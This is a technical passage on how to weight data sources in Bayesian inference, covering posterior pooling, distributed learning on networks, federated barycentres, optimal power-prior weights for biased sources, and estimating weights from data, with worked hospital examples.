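When the $K$ local posteriors are multiplied together, each learner's likelihood appears once, but the prior $\pi$ appears $K$ times. Dividing by $\pi^{K-1}$ corrects this. In *A Decentralized Approach to Bayesian Learning*, Parayil, Bai and colleagues (2021) avoid the problem by giving each learner the prior $\pi^{1/K}$, so the product contains $\pi$ once. If the learners use the full prior and the coordinator raises each local posterior to a weight $w_k$, the prior appears to the power $\sum_k w_k$, and multiplying by $\pi^{1-\sum_k w_k}$ corrects this. No correction is necessary if the prior is flat.

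Another way to count the prior once is to take a weighted geometric average, with powers $v_k$ that sum to one:

$$\prod_k p_k(\theta)^{v_k} \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)^{\sum_k v_k}\prod_k L_k(\theta)^{v_k} = \pi(\theta)\prod_k L_k(\theta)^{v_k}.$$

This is a weighted posterior with $w_k = v_k$. The likelihood weights also sum to one, so the rule averages the evidence instead of adding it. The overall strength, $\lambda = \sum_k v_k n_k$, is therefore only a weighted average of the sample sizes.

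Suppose ten hospitals each have 20 measurements that average 1.0, with noise of standard deviation 1. They share a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, which carries as much information as four measurements.

| Method | Total strength, in measurements | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 204 | 0.980 | 0.070 |
| Product of local posteriors | 240 | 0.833 | 0.065 |
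| Equal geometric average | 24 | 0.833 | 0.204 |

The plain product is more than two standard deviations from the exact answer. Adding hospitals makes this worse, because the mean stays at 0.833 while the standard deviation shrinks. The geometric average is the plain product raised to the power 1/10, so it has the same mean, but its standard deviation is almost three times too large. The geometric average would be the exact posterior if all ten hospitals had reported the same 20 patients.

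Equal powers also don't give the sources equal influence. In the running example, A has 20 measurements and B has 200, so B's local posterior is ten times as precise as A's. Powers of one half give a posterior with the same centre as ordinary pooling, 1.455, and a standard deviation of 0.095. If the coordinator sets the powers in proportion to sample size, as is common in federated learning, sample size counts twice, so the relative weights become proportional to $n_k^2$ and the centre moves to 1.495.

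### Learners on a network

Sensors and other devices often have no coordinator and can only communicate with their neighbours. Let each agent hold one source and receive one new observation per round. Agent $j$ gives weight $a_{jk}$ to agent $k$'s current belief, with $a_{jk} = 0$ if the two cannot communicate and $\sum_k a_{jk} = 1$. The *distributed Bayes rule* is

$$p^{\,j}_{t+1}(\theta) \;\propto\; p(x_{j,t+1}\mid\theta)\prod_{k=1}^K p^{\,k}_t(\theta)^{a_{jk}} .$$

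The agent takes a geometric average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs, then uses the result as the prior for its new observation. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2017) derive this rule from the optimisation form of Bayes' theorem in *Distributed Learning for Cooperative Inference*. They replace the single penalty $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ with $\sum_k a_{jk}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{\,k}_t)$, which penalises divergence from each neighbour's belief. Much of the literature calls such rules "non-Bayesian" because the agents don't know the whole network or each other's likelihoods and cannot compute the full posterior.

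An earlier paper, Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, contains the recursion that reveals each source's weight. Compare any two parameter values $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and let $\varphi^j_t$ be the log ratio of agent $j$'s beliefs in them. Let $\ell^j_t$ be the log likelihood ratio from the agent's observation in round $t$. The normalising constants cancel, so the rule becomes linear. With the agents stacked into vectors and the $a_{jk}$ into a communication matrix $A$,

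$$\varphi_{t+1} = A\varphi_t + \ell_{t+1}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \varphi_t = A^t\varphi_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{t} A^{t-s}\ell_s .$$

The weight of source $k$'s round-$s$ observation in agent $j$'s posterior is thus the $(j,k)$ entry of $A^{t-s}$. If the links are two-way, the network is connected and every agent keeps some weight on its own belief, all the rows of $A^r$ approach the same vector $v$ as $r$ grows. This is the *stationary vector* of the matrix, which satisfies

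$$v_k = \sum_j v_j a_{jk}, \qquad \sum_k v_k = 1 .$$

In the long run, then, $w_k = v_k$ for every agent. A matrix is *doubly stochastic* if its rows and columns each sum to one. For such a matrix, $v_k = 1/K$ solves the equation because $\sum_j a_{jk}/K = 1/K$, so all the sources get the same weight.

### Three hospitals

Suppose hospitals 1, 2 and 3 form a line, with hospital 2 in the middle. Each splits its weight equally among itself and its neighbours:

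$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0\\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3\\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first rows of the powers of $A$ give the weights in hospital 1's posterior.

| Rounds since the observation | From hospital 1 | From hospital 2 | From hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.317 | 0.428 | 0.255 |
| Long run | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.286 |

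The long-run weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. If hospital 2 measures a mean of 1.5 and the others measure 1.0, all three posteriors settle at about 1.214. If the biased hospital were at one end of the line instead, they would settle at about 1.143. The data and their quality are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the biased hospital's position.

Stubbornness also increases a hospital's weight:

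| Communication rule, with hospital 2 in the middle | Long-run weights | Common centre |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly stochastic | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.167 |
| Each hospital splits its weight equally | 0.286, 0.429, 0.286 | 1.214 |
| Hospital 2 keeps 0.8 for itself, the others split equally | 0.143, 0.714, 0.143 | 1.357 |

If hospital 2 ignored its neighbours completely, its long-run weight would be 1 and all the hospitals would settle at 1.5. The calculation of $v$ does not use the observations, so a hospital keeps its weight even if it is wrong. A doubly stochastic matrix gives equal weights, which removes the advantage of a central position, but these weights are no better justified as a measure of reliability.

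The agents can undo the effect of the network if they know $v$. If agent $k$ raises each new likelihood to a power $\beta_k$, its long-run weight is $v_k\beta_k$, so setting $\beta_k = w_k/v_k$ produces any desired $w_k$. With a doubly stochastic matrix, $\beta_k = K$ restores the ordinary pooled posterior, except that an agent overweights its most recent observations. Similarly, in the sampling algorithm of Parayil and colleagues, each agent multiplies its local gradient by the number of agents so that averaging over the network gives the full sum. *Distributed Fractional Bayesian Learning for Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) also combines a likelihood power with geometric averaging, but the power varies only over time and is the same for every agent, so it cannot correct for differences in reliability.

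### Guarantees and their limits

*Frequentist Guarantees of Distributed (Non)-Bayesian Inference* (Wu and Uribe, 2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) studies how the rule behaves over repeated samples. Its main results assume a fixed, connected network with two-way links and a symmetric communication matrix. The matrix's symmetry implies equal long-run weights. The results also assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, although the agents may use different models of it, and that the parameter is finite-dimensional with a unique best-fitting value $\theta_0$. The conditions on the prior and the likelihoods are otherwise similar to Miller's.

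Under these conditions every agent's posterior concentrates at $\theta_0$. If the models are correct, each posterior approaches a normal distribution with variance $1/(tV)$, where $V$ is the Fisher information in one observation, averaged over the agents. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation determines the parameter. Wu and Uribe describe this as parametric efficiency comparable to a single learner's.

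But the network has collected $Kt$ observations rather than $t$, and the centre of the posterior uses all of them. With three equally weighted hospitals that agree, the centre's sampling variance is about a third of the posterior variance, so a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 99.9% of the time. The intervals are valid but $\sqrt 3$ times wider than necessary. Wu and Uribe show that the intervals need not have their nominal coverage if an agent's model is misspecified.

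They also suggest that communication may protect against contaminated data, since each agent's uncertainty approaches the network average. This protection seems limited, because contaminated observations still move the posterior centre that all the agents share, even though averaging can stop one agent from having an unusually wide posterior.

Their bound on the posterior's expected error, on a scale like squared distance, is of order

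$$\frac1t + \frac{K\log K}{\nu t}\,(1+D_{\max}) + \frac{1}{K^2t}\sum_k \mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,p^{\,k}_{\theta_0}),$$

where $P_0$ is the true distribution, $p^{\,k}_{\theta}$ is agent $k$'s model, $\nu$ is the smallest positive entry of $A$, and $D_{\max}$ is the best achievable KL divergence for the agent with the worst model. Every term falls as $1/t$, so the network affects only the constant. The factor $K\log K$ is 23 for ten agents and 461 for a hundred. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that adding agents actually makes learning slower.

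Wu and Uribe extend the analysis to a network that works in each round with probability $\rho$ and otherwise leaves every agent isolated. Above $\rho = 2/K$, their bound improves with more frequent communication. For $0 < \rho < 2/K$, the network term is of order $K^2/(\nu t)$ regardless of $\rho$, and they suggest $2/K$ as a practical optimum. The network term cannot stay independent of $\rho$ when $\rho$ is very small. During a break in communication, an agent gives its own new observations weight 1 and everyone else's weight 0. The average break lasts about $1/\rho$ rounds, so the departure from equal weights must also grow as $1/\rho$.

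For a finite list of hypotheses, Nedić and colleagues proved in 2015 that beliefs in all but the best-fitting hypotheses eventually fall exponentially, even when the agents' data favour different hypotheses. The rate depends on the average KL gap per agent, not the total, which again reflects weights of $1/K$. With standard doubly stochastic weights, the exponential fall begins after a delay of order $K^2\log K$ rounds. On fixed networks, a version in which agents also use the previous round's beliefs cuts this delay to order $K\log K$.

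### Three corrupted agents

The same paper tests the rule on a localisation problem. Each agent receives noisy measurements of its distance from a target, and the agents must together pick the target's position from a grid of 10,000 points. In one simulation, the network included ten agents with no measurements and three whose corrupted observations pointed to the centre of the grid. Beliefs concentrated on the optimal hypothesis under both geometric rules, but not under two earlier rules that average beliefs arithmetically.

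The result is encouraging, but it depends on the honest agents' data outweighing the corrupted data. With equal weights, the beliefs concentrate on the grid point with the smallest total KL divergence from all the agents' data, including the corrupted data. On a coarse grid, this can remove the effect of corruption entirely. If the grid for the three hospitals contained only 1.0 and 1.5, the two honest hospitals would outweigh the biased one and all the probability would go to 1.0. With a continuous parameter, equal weights still give 1.167.

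The corrupted agents in the simulation also followed the rule. A malicious agent could do more harm by reporting zero probability for a hypothesis, which would eventually force every other agent's belief in that hypothesis to zero, however small the malicious agent's weight.

### Barycentres of local posteriors

In *federated learning*, a server repeatedly sends a model to clients, which train it on their own data and return it for aggregation. *Information-Geometric Barycenters for Bayesian Federated Learning* (Jamoussi, Serra and colleagues, 2024) treats aggregation as finding a *barycentre*, the distribution $q$ with the smallest weighted average divergence from the clients' posteriors $p_k$. The choice of divergence determines the aggregation rule. For example, minimising $\sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_k)$, where $v_k$ is the weight of client $k$, gives the weighted geometric average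 of the posteriors.

The *Wasserstein* barycentre instead uses the squared distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. For normal posteriors with independent coordinates, it averages the means and the standard deviations. Jamoussi and colleagues compare these two rules with three simpler ones that average the means and combine the variances in different ways. Applied with equal weights to the local posteriors from A and B, the rules give:

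| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling, for comparison | 1.455 | 0.067 |
| Geometric average | 1.455 | 0.095 |
| Wasserstein barycentre | 1.25 | 0.147 |
| Average the variances | 1.25 | 0.166 |
| Average the log variances | 1.25 | 0.126 |
| Sum the variances times squared weights | 1.25 | 0.117 |

Only the geometric average uses B's greater precision to set the mean, which helps unless B is biased. If $K$ clients have identical posteriors, every rule except the last returns that same posterior. The last rule divides the variance by $K$, which is correct for independent, unbiased sources of equal size.

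The choice among the five rules mattered little when Jamoussi and colleagues trained image classifiers on three datasets split among ten clients, with the labels distributed unevenly. With two Bayesian layers, mean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images ranged from 64.0% to 65.2% across the rules, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points. No rule had a statistically significant advantage in how well its models predicted the data. One likely reason for the similar scores is that all five rules give the same mean when the clients' posteriors are equally wide. With two Bayesian layers, the results on two of the datasets contradict the paper's claim that the Bayesian methods consistently beat ordinary parameter averaging.

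Because the rules differ little in accuracy, the choice between them may depend on convenience. In *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025), clients send covariance matrices, so the server can use either barycentre. An earlier method built on second derivatives allowed only the geometric one.

*Personalized Bayesian Federated Learning with Wasserstein Barycenter Aggregation* (Wei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of normal posteriors. Each client represents its posterior with ten sample points, and the server computes a Wasserstein barycentre of the points, which becomes the clients' next prior. The experiments used 50, 100 and 200 clients on four image datasets. Each client's data covered only five of the ten labels, or ten of the hundred in CIFAR-100. The method had the highest accuracy in 10 of the 12 settings,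 always by less than one percentage point.

This is hard to attribute to the barycentre, because the method also changes how clients compute their posteriors, and Wei and colleagues list no ablation that replaces the barycentre with another rule. Their proof that the barycentre converges to the true parameter assumes that all clients share the same true parameter, so it does not cover sources whose true parameters differ.

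Using the aggregate as the next prior also changes the likelihood weights, because clients update on the same data again in later rounds. With geometric averaging, each round adds $1/K$ on average to the exponent on each client's likelihood, so this weight is about $R/K$ after $R$ rounds. The Wasserstein barycentre gives the same result for normal posteriors of equal width, although the smoothing that Wei and colleagues apply to the prior would weaken the effect. After the 100 rounds in their experiments, the weight would be about 2 with 50 clients and 0.5 with 200.

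## How much weight a mismatched source should get

Network position, sample size and the number of training rounds can all change a source's weight, but none of them measures how far the source is from the target. A learner who knows that distance can calculate the best weight, and Reznik derives a formula for doing so with a single source.

Suppose the source has $n$ observations from $P_S$ and the target distribution is $P_T$. A model with $d$ parameters contains both distributions, at $\theta_S$ and $\theta_T$. Their divergence per observation is $D = \mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_T)$. The learner builds a power prior from the source data with weight $w$, then predicts $N$ target observations one at a time, updating on each at full weight. The predictive risk $R(w)$ is the learner's expected total log loss minus the expected total log loss of a forecaster who knows $P_T$.

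### Deriving the weight

When $N$ is large, the risk depends on the prior only through its density at the target's true parameter. A standard expansion gives

$$R(w) \approx \frac d2 \log\frac{N}{2\pi e} + \frac12\log\det I - \mathbb{E}\log \pi_w(\theta_T),$$

where $I$ is the Fisher information in one observation and $\pi_w$ is the prior built from the source. This prior is roughly normal, with its peak at the source's best-fitting value $\hat\theta$ and precision $wnI$. Its log density at $\theta_T$ is therefore about

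$$\frac d2\log\frac{wn}{2\pi} + \frac12\log\det I - w\big[\log L(\hat\theta) - \log L(\theta_T)\big].$$

The expected value of the bracket has two parts. By the definition of $D$, the source's true parameter beats the target's by $nD$ on average. The fitted value $\hat\theta$ beats the source's true parameter by a further $d/2$, because fitting each parameter to noise gains half a nat on average (Wilks' theorem). Substituting,

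$$R(w) \approx \frac d2\log\frac{N}{wn} + w\left(nD + \frac d2\right) - \frac d2,$$

plus a constant if the Fisher information differs between source and target.

The logarithm falls as $w$ grows, because a sharper prior leaves less to learn from the target. The term $wnD$ is the cost of centring the prior on the wrong value, and $wd/2$ is the cost of trusting the noise in the source's estimate. Setting the derivative $-d/(2w) + nD + d/2$ to zero gives

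$$w^* = \frac{d}{2nD + d}, \qquad \frac{1}{E^*} = \frac1n + \frac{2D}{d},$$

where $E^* = w^*n$ is the borrowed sample size. A source that matches the target has $D = 0$ and gets full weight. Otherwise the source never counts for more than $d/(2D)$ observations, however large it is. As $n$ grows the best weight goes to zero but the borrowed sample size does not, so an estimated weight that collapses to zero is not necessarily a mistake.

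In the running example, suppose B's true offset is 0.5. Then $D = 0.125$ nats, and each of B's 200 measurements gets a weight of $1/51$. Together they count as much as 3.9 measurements from A, and this total would stay below 4 however many measurements B had. The estimate is $(20\times1.0 + 3.9\times1.5)/23.9 = 1.08$, compared with 1.0 from A alone and 1.455 from pooling all the measurements at full weight.

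The next table shows how quickly a source becomes less useful as its offset grows. It gives the root-mean-square error from combining A's 20 measurements with B's 200 at the best weight. The error from A alone is 0.224.

| True offset of B | $D$ | Best weight | Borrowed sample size | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 200 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.333 | 66.7 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 14.8 | 0.169 |
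| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 3.9 | 0.204 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.218 |

### Squared error gives the same weight

One might worry that the formula depends on scoring the learner by log loss. Reznik expects squared error to lead to a similar trade-off with a different constant. For a normal mean, though, the constant is the same. If B has offset $\delta$ and borrowed sample size $E = wn$, the expected squared error of the posterior centre is

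$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + E^2(\delta^2 + \sigma^2/n)}{(N+E)^2},$$

which is smallest at $E = \sigma^2/(\delta^2 + \sigma^2/n)$. Since $D = \delta^2/2\sigma^2$, this is $E^*$ again. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the general formula for combining two estimates when the bias of one is known. For independent estimates, the biased one's share is the variance of the unbiased one divided by the sum of both variances and the squared bias. Here that is $0.05/(0.05+0.005+0.25) = 0.164$, which matches $3.9/23.9$.

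The weight $w^*=1/(1+n\delta^2/\sigma^2)$ is also the random-offset weight, with the known $\delta^2$ in place of the variance $\tau^2$. At this weight the posterior variance $\sigma^2/(N+E^*)$ equals the expected squared error, and with an offset of 0.5 the 95% interval covers the target mean 95% of the time. A normal prediction has the lowest expected log loss when its stated variance matches its expected squared error. Since $w^*$ gives this match and also minimises the squared error, it is exactly optimal for predicting the next target measurement, for any $N$.

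Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, reach the same weight differently, by minimising the expected KL divergence between the target and a model fitted to all the data. They assume that the source and target samples are of comparable size and that the offset shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The best weight is then $1/(1+tn)$, where $t$ is the squared offset per parameter, measured by the Fisher information. For small offsets, $t \approx 2D/d$, which gives $w^*$.

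None of these formulas includes the target sample size. Reznik proves that, for categorical data, one constant weight is best at every step to leading order, so the learner doesn't need to lower the source's weight as target data come in. Updating already reduces the source's influence as those data accumulate. In the running example, B's share of the total is 16% with 20 target measurements and would be 0.2% with 2,000.

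### Checks against exact calculations

For success-or-failure data, Reznik computes the risk exactly, without the large-sample approximations. The table covers 4,096 target observations and a Jeffreys initial prior, which adds half a success and half a failure to the counts.

| Success rate, source and target | $n$ | Predicted weight | Exact best weight | Risk at exact best weight, nats | Risk at full weight, nats |
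|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.50 | 50 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 3.26 | 6.28 |
| 0.30 and 0.50 | 200 | 0.0295 | 0.0264 | 3.22 | 17.2 |
| 0.30 and 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.0060 | 0.0054 | 3.21 | 67.4 |
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.0242 | 0.0239 | 2.56 | 17.0 |
| 0.45 and 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.0908 | 0.0895 | 1.91 | 4.84 |
| 0.20 and 0.35 | 500 | 0.0181 | 0.0170 | 3.02 | 25.5 |

The predicted weights are 1% to 12% too high. In the first three rows, the source grows twentyfold, but its predicted borrowed size rises only from 5.4 to 6.0.

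Ignoring the source would give a risk of about 3.9 nats in every row, by the standard expansion for a Jeffreys prior. So all six sources raise the risk at full weight and lower it at the best weight, though the reduction is often modest. With rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and 1,000 source observations, the best weight lowers the risk by about 0.7 nats compared with ignoring the source, while full weight raises it by more than 63.

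The same law applies to data compression, where log loss is the length of the compressed file. Reznik (2026), in *Optimal Weighting of Training Data in Adaptive Coding*, compresses each of ten English texts, using the other nine as the source. The model treats characters as independent draws from an alphabet of 256, which is false for English. With $D$ estimated from the differences among the nine source texts, the law gives weights of 0.00014 to 0.00021, so about three million source characters count for roughly 500.

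Compared with ignoring the sources, these weights cut the excess length by 20%, and the best fixed weights in hindsight would have cut it by 23%. Giving the sources full weight made it 23 times larger. The absolute saving was only about 0.001 bits per character, on texts that take 4.5 to 5.2 bits per character, because 500 borrowed characters add little to a text of 50,000 or more.

### The cost of a wrong weight

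At the best weight, the borrowing penalty $w(nD + d/2)$ equals $d/2$, whatever the values of $n$ and $D$. If the learner uses $c$ times the best weight, this penalty becomes $cd/2$ and the logarithmic term falls by $(d/2)\log c$. The total is therefore $(d/2)(c - 1 - \log c)$ nats higher than at the best weight.

| Weight used, relative to the best | Extra risk per parameter, nats |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.70 |
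| Half | 0.10 |
| Double | 0.15 |
| Ten times | 3.35 |

A twofold error in either direction does little harm, because near the optimum the gain from a sharper prior almost cancels the extra risk from borrowing. A larger error can do much more harm if the estimate of $D$ is too low, because the source then gets too much weight. With success rates of 0.3 and 0.5, ten times the best weight gives a risk of about 6.6 nats, compared with 3.9 from ignoring the source. Reznik's conclusion that $D$ need only be estimated to within an order of magnitude is therefore too optimistic for low estimates. A learner who is unsure of $D$ should use a high estimate.

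In the compression experiment, the law's weight for one text was about a sixth of the best weight in hindsight, which is a large error in the safer direction. The formula predicts that this error adds 0.0021 bits per character, and the actual increase was 0.0017.

At full weight, the extreme case of too much borrowing, a mismatched source adds $nD$ nats of loss compared with a matching source of the same size. At the best weight it adds only $(d/2)\log(1+2nD/d)$. In the running example these are 25 and 2.0 nats. Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, found the same contrast for a single dataset whose model might be wrong. They choose the likelihood power that brings the posterior closest, on average, to the one from a correct model. The formula for this power has the same shape as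 $w^*$, and the loss again grows logarithmically with the mismatch instead of linearly.

### Discounting all the data or keeping a subset

If B is worth only four measurements, the learner could keep four of them at full weight and discard the rest. By the risk formula, a subset of size $m$ at full weight has risk $(d/2)\log(N/m) + mD$, which is smallest at $m = d/(2D)$. Reznik shows that this is worse than discounting the whole source by

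$$\frac d2\left[1 - \log\left(1+\frac{d}{2Dn}\right)\right]$$

nats, which approaches $d/2$ for a large source. The reason is the extra noise in a subset's average. With four measurements from B, the expected squared distance from the target mean is $0.25+0.25 = 0.5$, compared with 0.255 for all 200.

The best size for a subset also depends on how much target data the learner has. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Data Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, minimise the expected KL divergence of the fitted model and find that the learner should keep $N/(2Nt-1)$ source observations if $Nt > 1/2$, up to the number available, and otherwise all of them. With 20 measurements from A and an offset of 0.5, the answer is about two measurements from B. With only two measurements from A, it is all 200. The best weight is $1/51$ in both cases, and discounting gives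 smaller errors:

| Measurements from A | A alone | Best subset of B | All of B, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.224 | 0.218 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.411 |

The second row also shows that giving a biased source full weight can be much better than ignoring it when the target has very little data. In this example, pooling A with B beats using A alone if A has four or fewer measurements.

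Image classification shows a similar pattern. Zhang, Chu and colleagues trained classifiers with ten labelled target images per class and all the images from several other sources, such as sketches or clip art. Average accuracy on two collections of images was:

| Method | DomainNet | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Target images only | 16.7% | 45.2% |
| All sources at full weight | 54.3% | 77.2% |
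| Selected subsets at full weight | 55.8% | 78.2% |
| All sources, weighted | 57.1% | 79.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from including the sources, and weighting them adds two to three points. Neural networks are far from satisfying the theory's assumption of small offsets in a well-behaved model, so these results support the general approach more than the exact formula.

### What the learner has to know

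The formula requires $D$, which depends on the unknown target parameter. Oberst and colleagues point out that estimating a source's bias is at least as hard as the original problem, because the variance of the gap between two independent averages is the sum of their variances. In the running example, the gap has a variance of 0.055, while A's average has a variance of 0.05. A weight based on a wrong offset can make the estimate worse. The weight of $1/51$ improves on A alone only if the true offset is below 0.75.

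If the learner knows the offset, the best weight improves the estimate however large the offset is. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) proves this for normal means and relates it to Stein's paradox. With three or more means, a learner can choose the weight from the data and have a lower total squared error than with the target data alone. With a single mean, as in the running example, no method can guarantee an improvement at every offset.

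In practice, poor estimates can cancel the benefit of weighting. When Zhang, Chu and colleagues computed the weights once at the start of training and kept them fixed, accuracy on Office-Home was 75.7%, lower than with all sources at full weight. Accuracy rose to 79.6% when they updated the weights as the target model improved.

More data from each source does not always solve the problem. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, study classification with many sources that share the same best classifier but differ in how informative they are. They prove that no method can always match a learner who knows which sources are good, however large each source is. Their construction requires the number of sources to grow exponentially with the size of each source, so little follows for a learner with data from five hospitals.

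### When the model does not fit the source

The term $d/2$ in the risk assumes that the model describes the source correctly. If it doesn't, the variance of the fitted value takes the "sandwich" form $H^{-1}JH^{-1}/n$, as *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) explains. Here $H$ is the average curvature of the log loss and $J$ is the variance of its gradient, and the two are equal when the model is correct. The noise term then becomes half the trace of $JH^{-1}$, and the best weight becomes

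$$w^* = \frac{d}{2nD + \operatorname{tr}(JH^{-1})}.$$

$D$ also changes meaning and is now the extra risk on the source from using the target's parameter instead of the source's best-fitting one.

If B has the right mean but twice the assumed noise, then $D = 0$ and $JH^{-1} = 4$, which gives the weight of $1/4$ found earlier. But the full KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.81 nats, because their spreads differ. A learner who put this figure into the original formula would count B's 200 measurements as 0.6 of a measurement.

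The derivation also assumes that the borrowed sample size is large but much smaller than the target sample. This does not matter for normal means, where the law is exact, and in the success-or-failure calculations the law is accurate with only six borrowed observations. But when $D$ exceeds $d/2$, the law allows less than one borrowed observation, and for most models the initial prior then matters as much as the source. Reznik's proof also does not cover censored survival data or studies with random covariates.

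### Two biased sources

With several sources, it is natural to apply the formula to each one separately. This can go badly wrong, because $D$ measures the size of an offset but not its direction. For normal means with offsets $\delta_k$ and borrowed sample sizes $E_k = w_kn_k$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + \sum_k E_k^2\sigma^2/n_k + \big(\sum_k E_k\delta_k\big)^2}{\big(N+\sum_k E_k\big)^2},$$

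with the sums running over the sources other than the target. Zhang, Chu and colleagues prove a version for general models and compute the best weights from it. Expanding the squared sum produces terms such as $2E_BE_C\delta_B\delta_C$, which are negative when two offsets have opposite signs and positive when they have the same sign.

Suppose A has its 20 measurements, and sources B and C have 200 each.

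| Offsets of B and C | One-source weights | Error with these weights | Best joint weights | Error with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.020 and 0.020 | 0.161 | 1 and 1 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 and −0.1 | 0.020 and 0.333 | 0.089 | 0.245 and 1.15 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.020 and 0.333 | 0.119 | 0 and 0.333 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.020 and 0.020 | 0.214 | 0.010 and 0.010 | 0.204 |

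If the offsets are equal and opposite, they cancel, and the learner should give both sources full weight. If both offsets are 0.5, each weight should be about half as large, as with any two large sources that share an offset. If B's offset is 0.5 and C's is 0.1, B should get no weight, although it would be worth using if C did not exist.

Relying on the offsets cancelling is risky. If a learner gives B and C full weight, believing their offsets are 0.5 and −0.5, but both are actually 0.5, the error is 0.479. That is more than twice the error from A alone.

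Gravestock and Held similarly object to setting each historical study's weight separately. Such weights measure how similar each study is to the new one, but they may not suit the studies in combination. They are right on average if the offsets are independent and centred on zero, because the cross-terms then average out. They are riskiest when many sources share a bias, for instance from the same faulty instrument. With ten sources of 200 measurements, all with an offset of 0.5, a learner using the one-source weights would borrow 39 measurements in total instead of 4. The error would then be 0.34, about 50% higher than if the learner had ignored all ten sources.

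## Estimating the weights from data

The formulas for the best weight require the source's offset, which the learner does not know. The data give some information about the offset, since a source that disagrees with the target is more likely to be biased. Many statisticians therefore treat the weights as additional unknowns and estimate them along with $\theta$. This works only if they first change the likelihood.

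### Why the raw likelihood cannot choose a weight

Suppose the learner maximises $\prod_k L_k(\theta)^{w_k}$ over both $\theta$ and the weights. The logarithm, $\sum_k w_k \log L_k(\theta)$, is linear in each weight, so the maximum is always at one end of the allowed range. With discrete data, every likelihood is a probability, so its logarithm is never positive. The best weight is then 0 for every source, which means the learner ignores all the data.

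With continuous data, the estimated weights depend on the units of measurement. In the running example, suppose the measurements in each source have a sample variance of 1. Source B's log likelihood at its own average is then about $-284$, so B gets a weight of 0. If the learner records the same measurements in units ten times larger, every density rises tenfold, the log likelihood becomes $+177$, and B gets the largest weight allowed.

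A prior on the weights does not fix this. The *joint power prior*, an early proposal, multiplies the raw powered likelihood by a prior for $\theta$ and $w$. For a historical trial with 60 successes in 100 patients, the likelihood at $\theta = 0.6$ is $e^{-67}$ if the learner records the outcomes in order, but 0.08 if it records only the total, because many orders give the same total. Both records contain the same information about $\theta$, yet giving the trial full weight incurs a penalty of 67 nats in the first case and 2.5 in the second. *hdbayes* (Alt, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an R package for borrowing from historical data, gives this violation of the likelihood principle as the reason for adding a normalising constant when the weight is random.

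The learner can normalise the powered likelihood over the data or over the parameter. These repairs give very different weights.

### Normalising over the data

Hobson and colleagues turn the powered likelihood back into a probability distribution for the data:

$$p(x_k \mid \theta, w_k) = \frac{L_k(\theta)^{w_k}}{\int L_k(\theta)^{w_k}\,dx_k}.$$

Let source $k$ have $n_k$ normal measurements with known covariance, and let $\chi_k^2(\theta)$ be the sum of its squared residuals, each divided by the noise variance if the errors are independent. Powering multiplies the precision by $w_k$, so the normalised likelihood is proportional to

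$$w_k^{n_k/2}\exp\{-w_k\chi_k^2(\theta)/2\}.$$

The new factor $w_k^{n_k/2}$ increases with $w_k$, while the exponential decreases. Their product is largest at $w_k = n_k/\chi_k^2$, which is 1 when the residuals are as large as the model predicts.

Hobson and colleagues then need a prior for the weight. They argue that an analyst would expect a weight of 1 before seeing any discrepancy, and among distributions on the positive numbers with mean 1 they choose the one with maximum entropy, $e^{-w_k}$. Integrating out the weight gives

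$$\int_0^\infty w_k^{n_k/2}e^{-w_k(\chi_k^2/2+1)}\,dw_k \;\propto\; (\chi_k^2+2)^{-(n_k/2+1)}.$$

Minus twice the logarithm is $(n_k+2)\log(\chi_k^2+2)$, whose slope in $\theta$ is $\frac{n_k+2}{\chi_k^2+2}$ times the slope of $\chi_k^2$. With a flat prior on $\theta$, the posterior therefore peaks where a weighted posterior would peak with weights

$$w_k = \frac{n_k+2}{\chi_k^2(\theta)+2}.$$

The weights depend on $\theta$ and $\theta$ depends on the weights, so the learner has to solve for both together.

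An earlier version of the method used the prior $1/w_k$. For large datasets, this prior gives almost the same estimates as the exponential prior, but it does not integrate to one, so the learner cannot compute the probability of the data under the model. The learner can compute it with the exponential prior. The ratio of this probability to the probability of the data under the model without weights, called the *evidence ratio*, tests whether the data support using weights.

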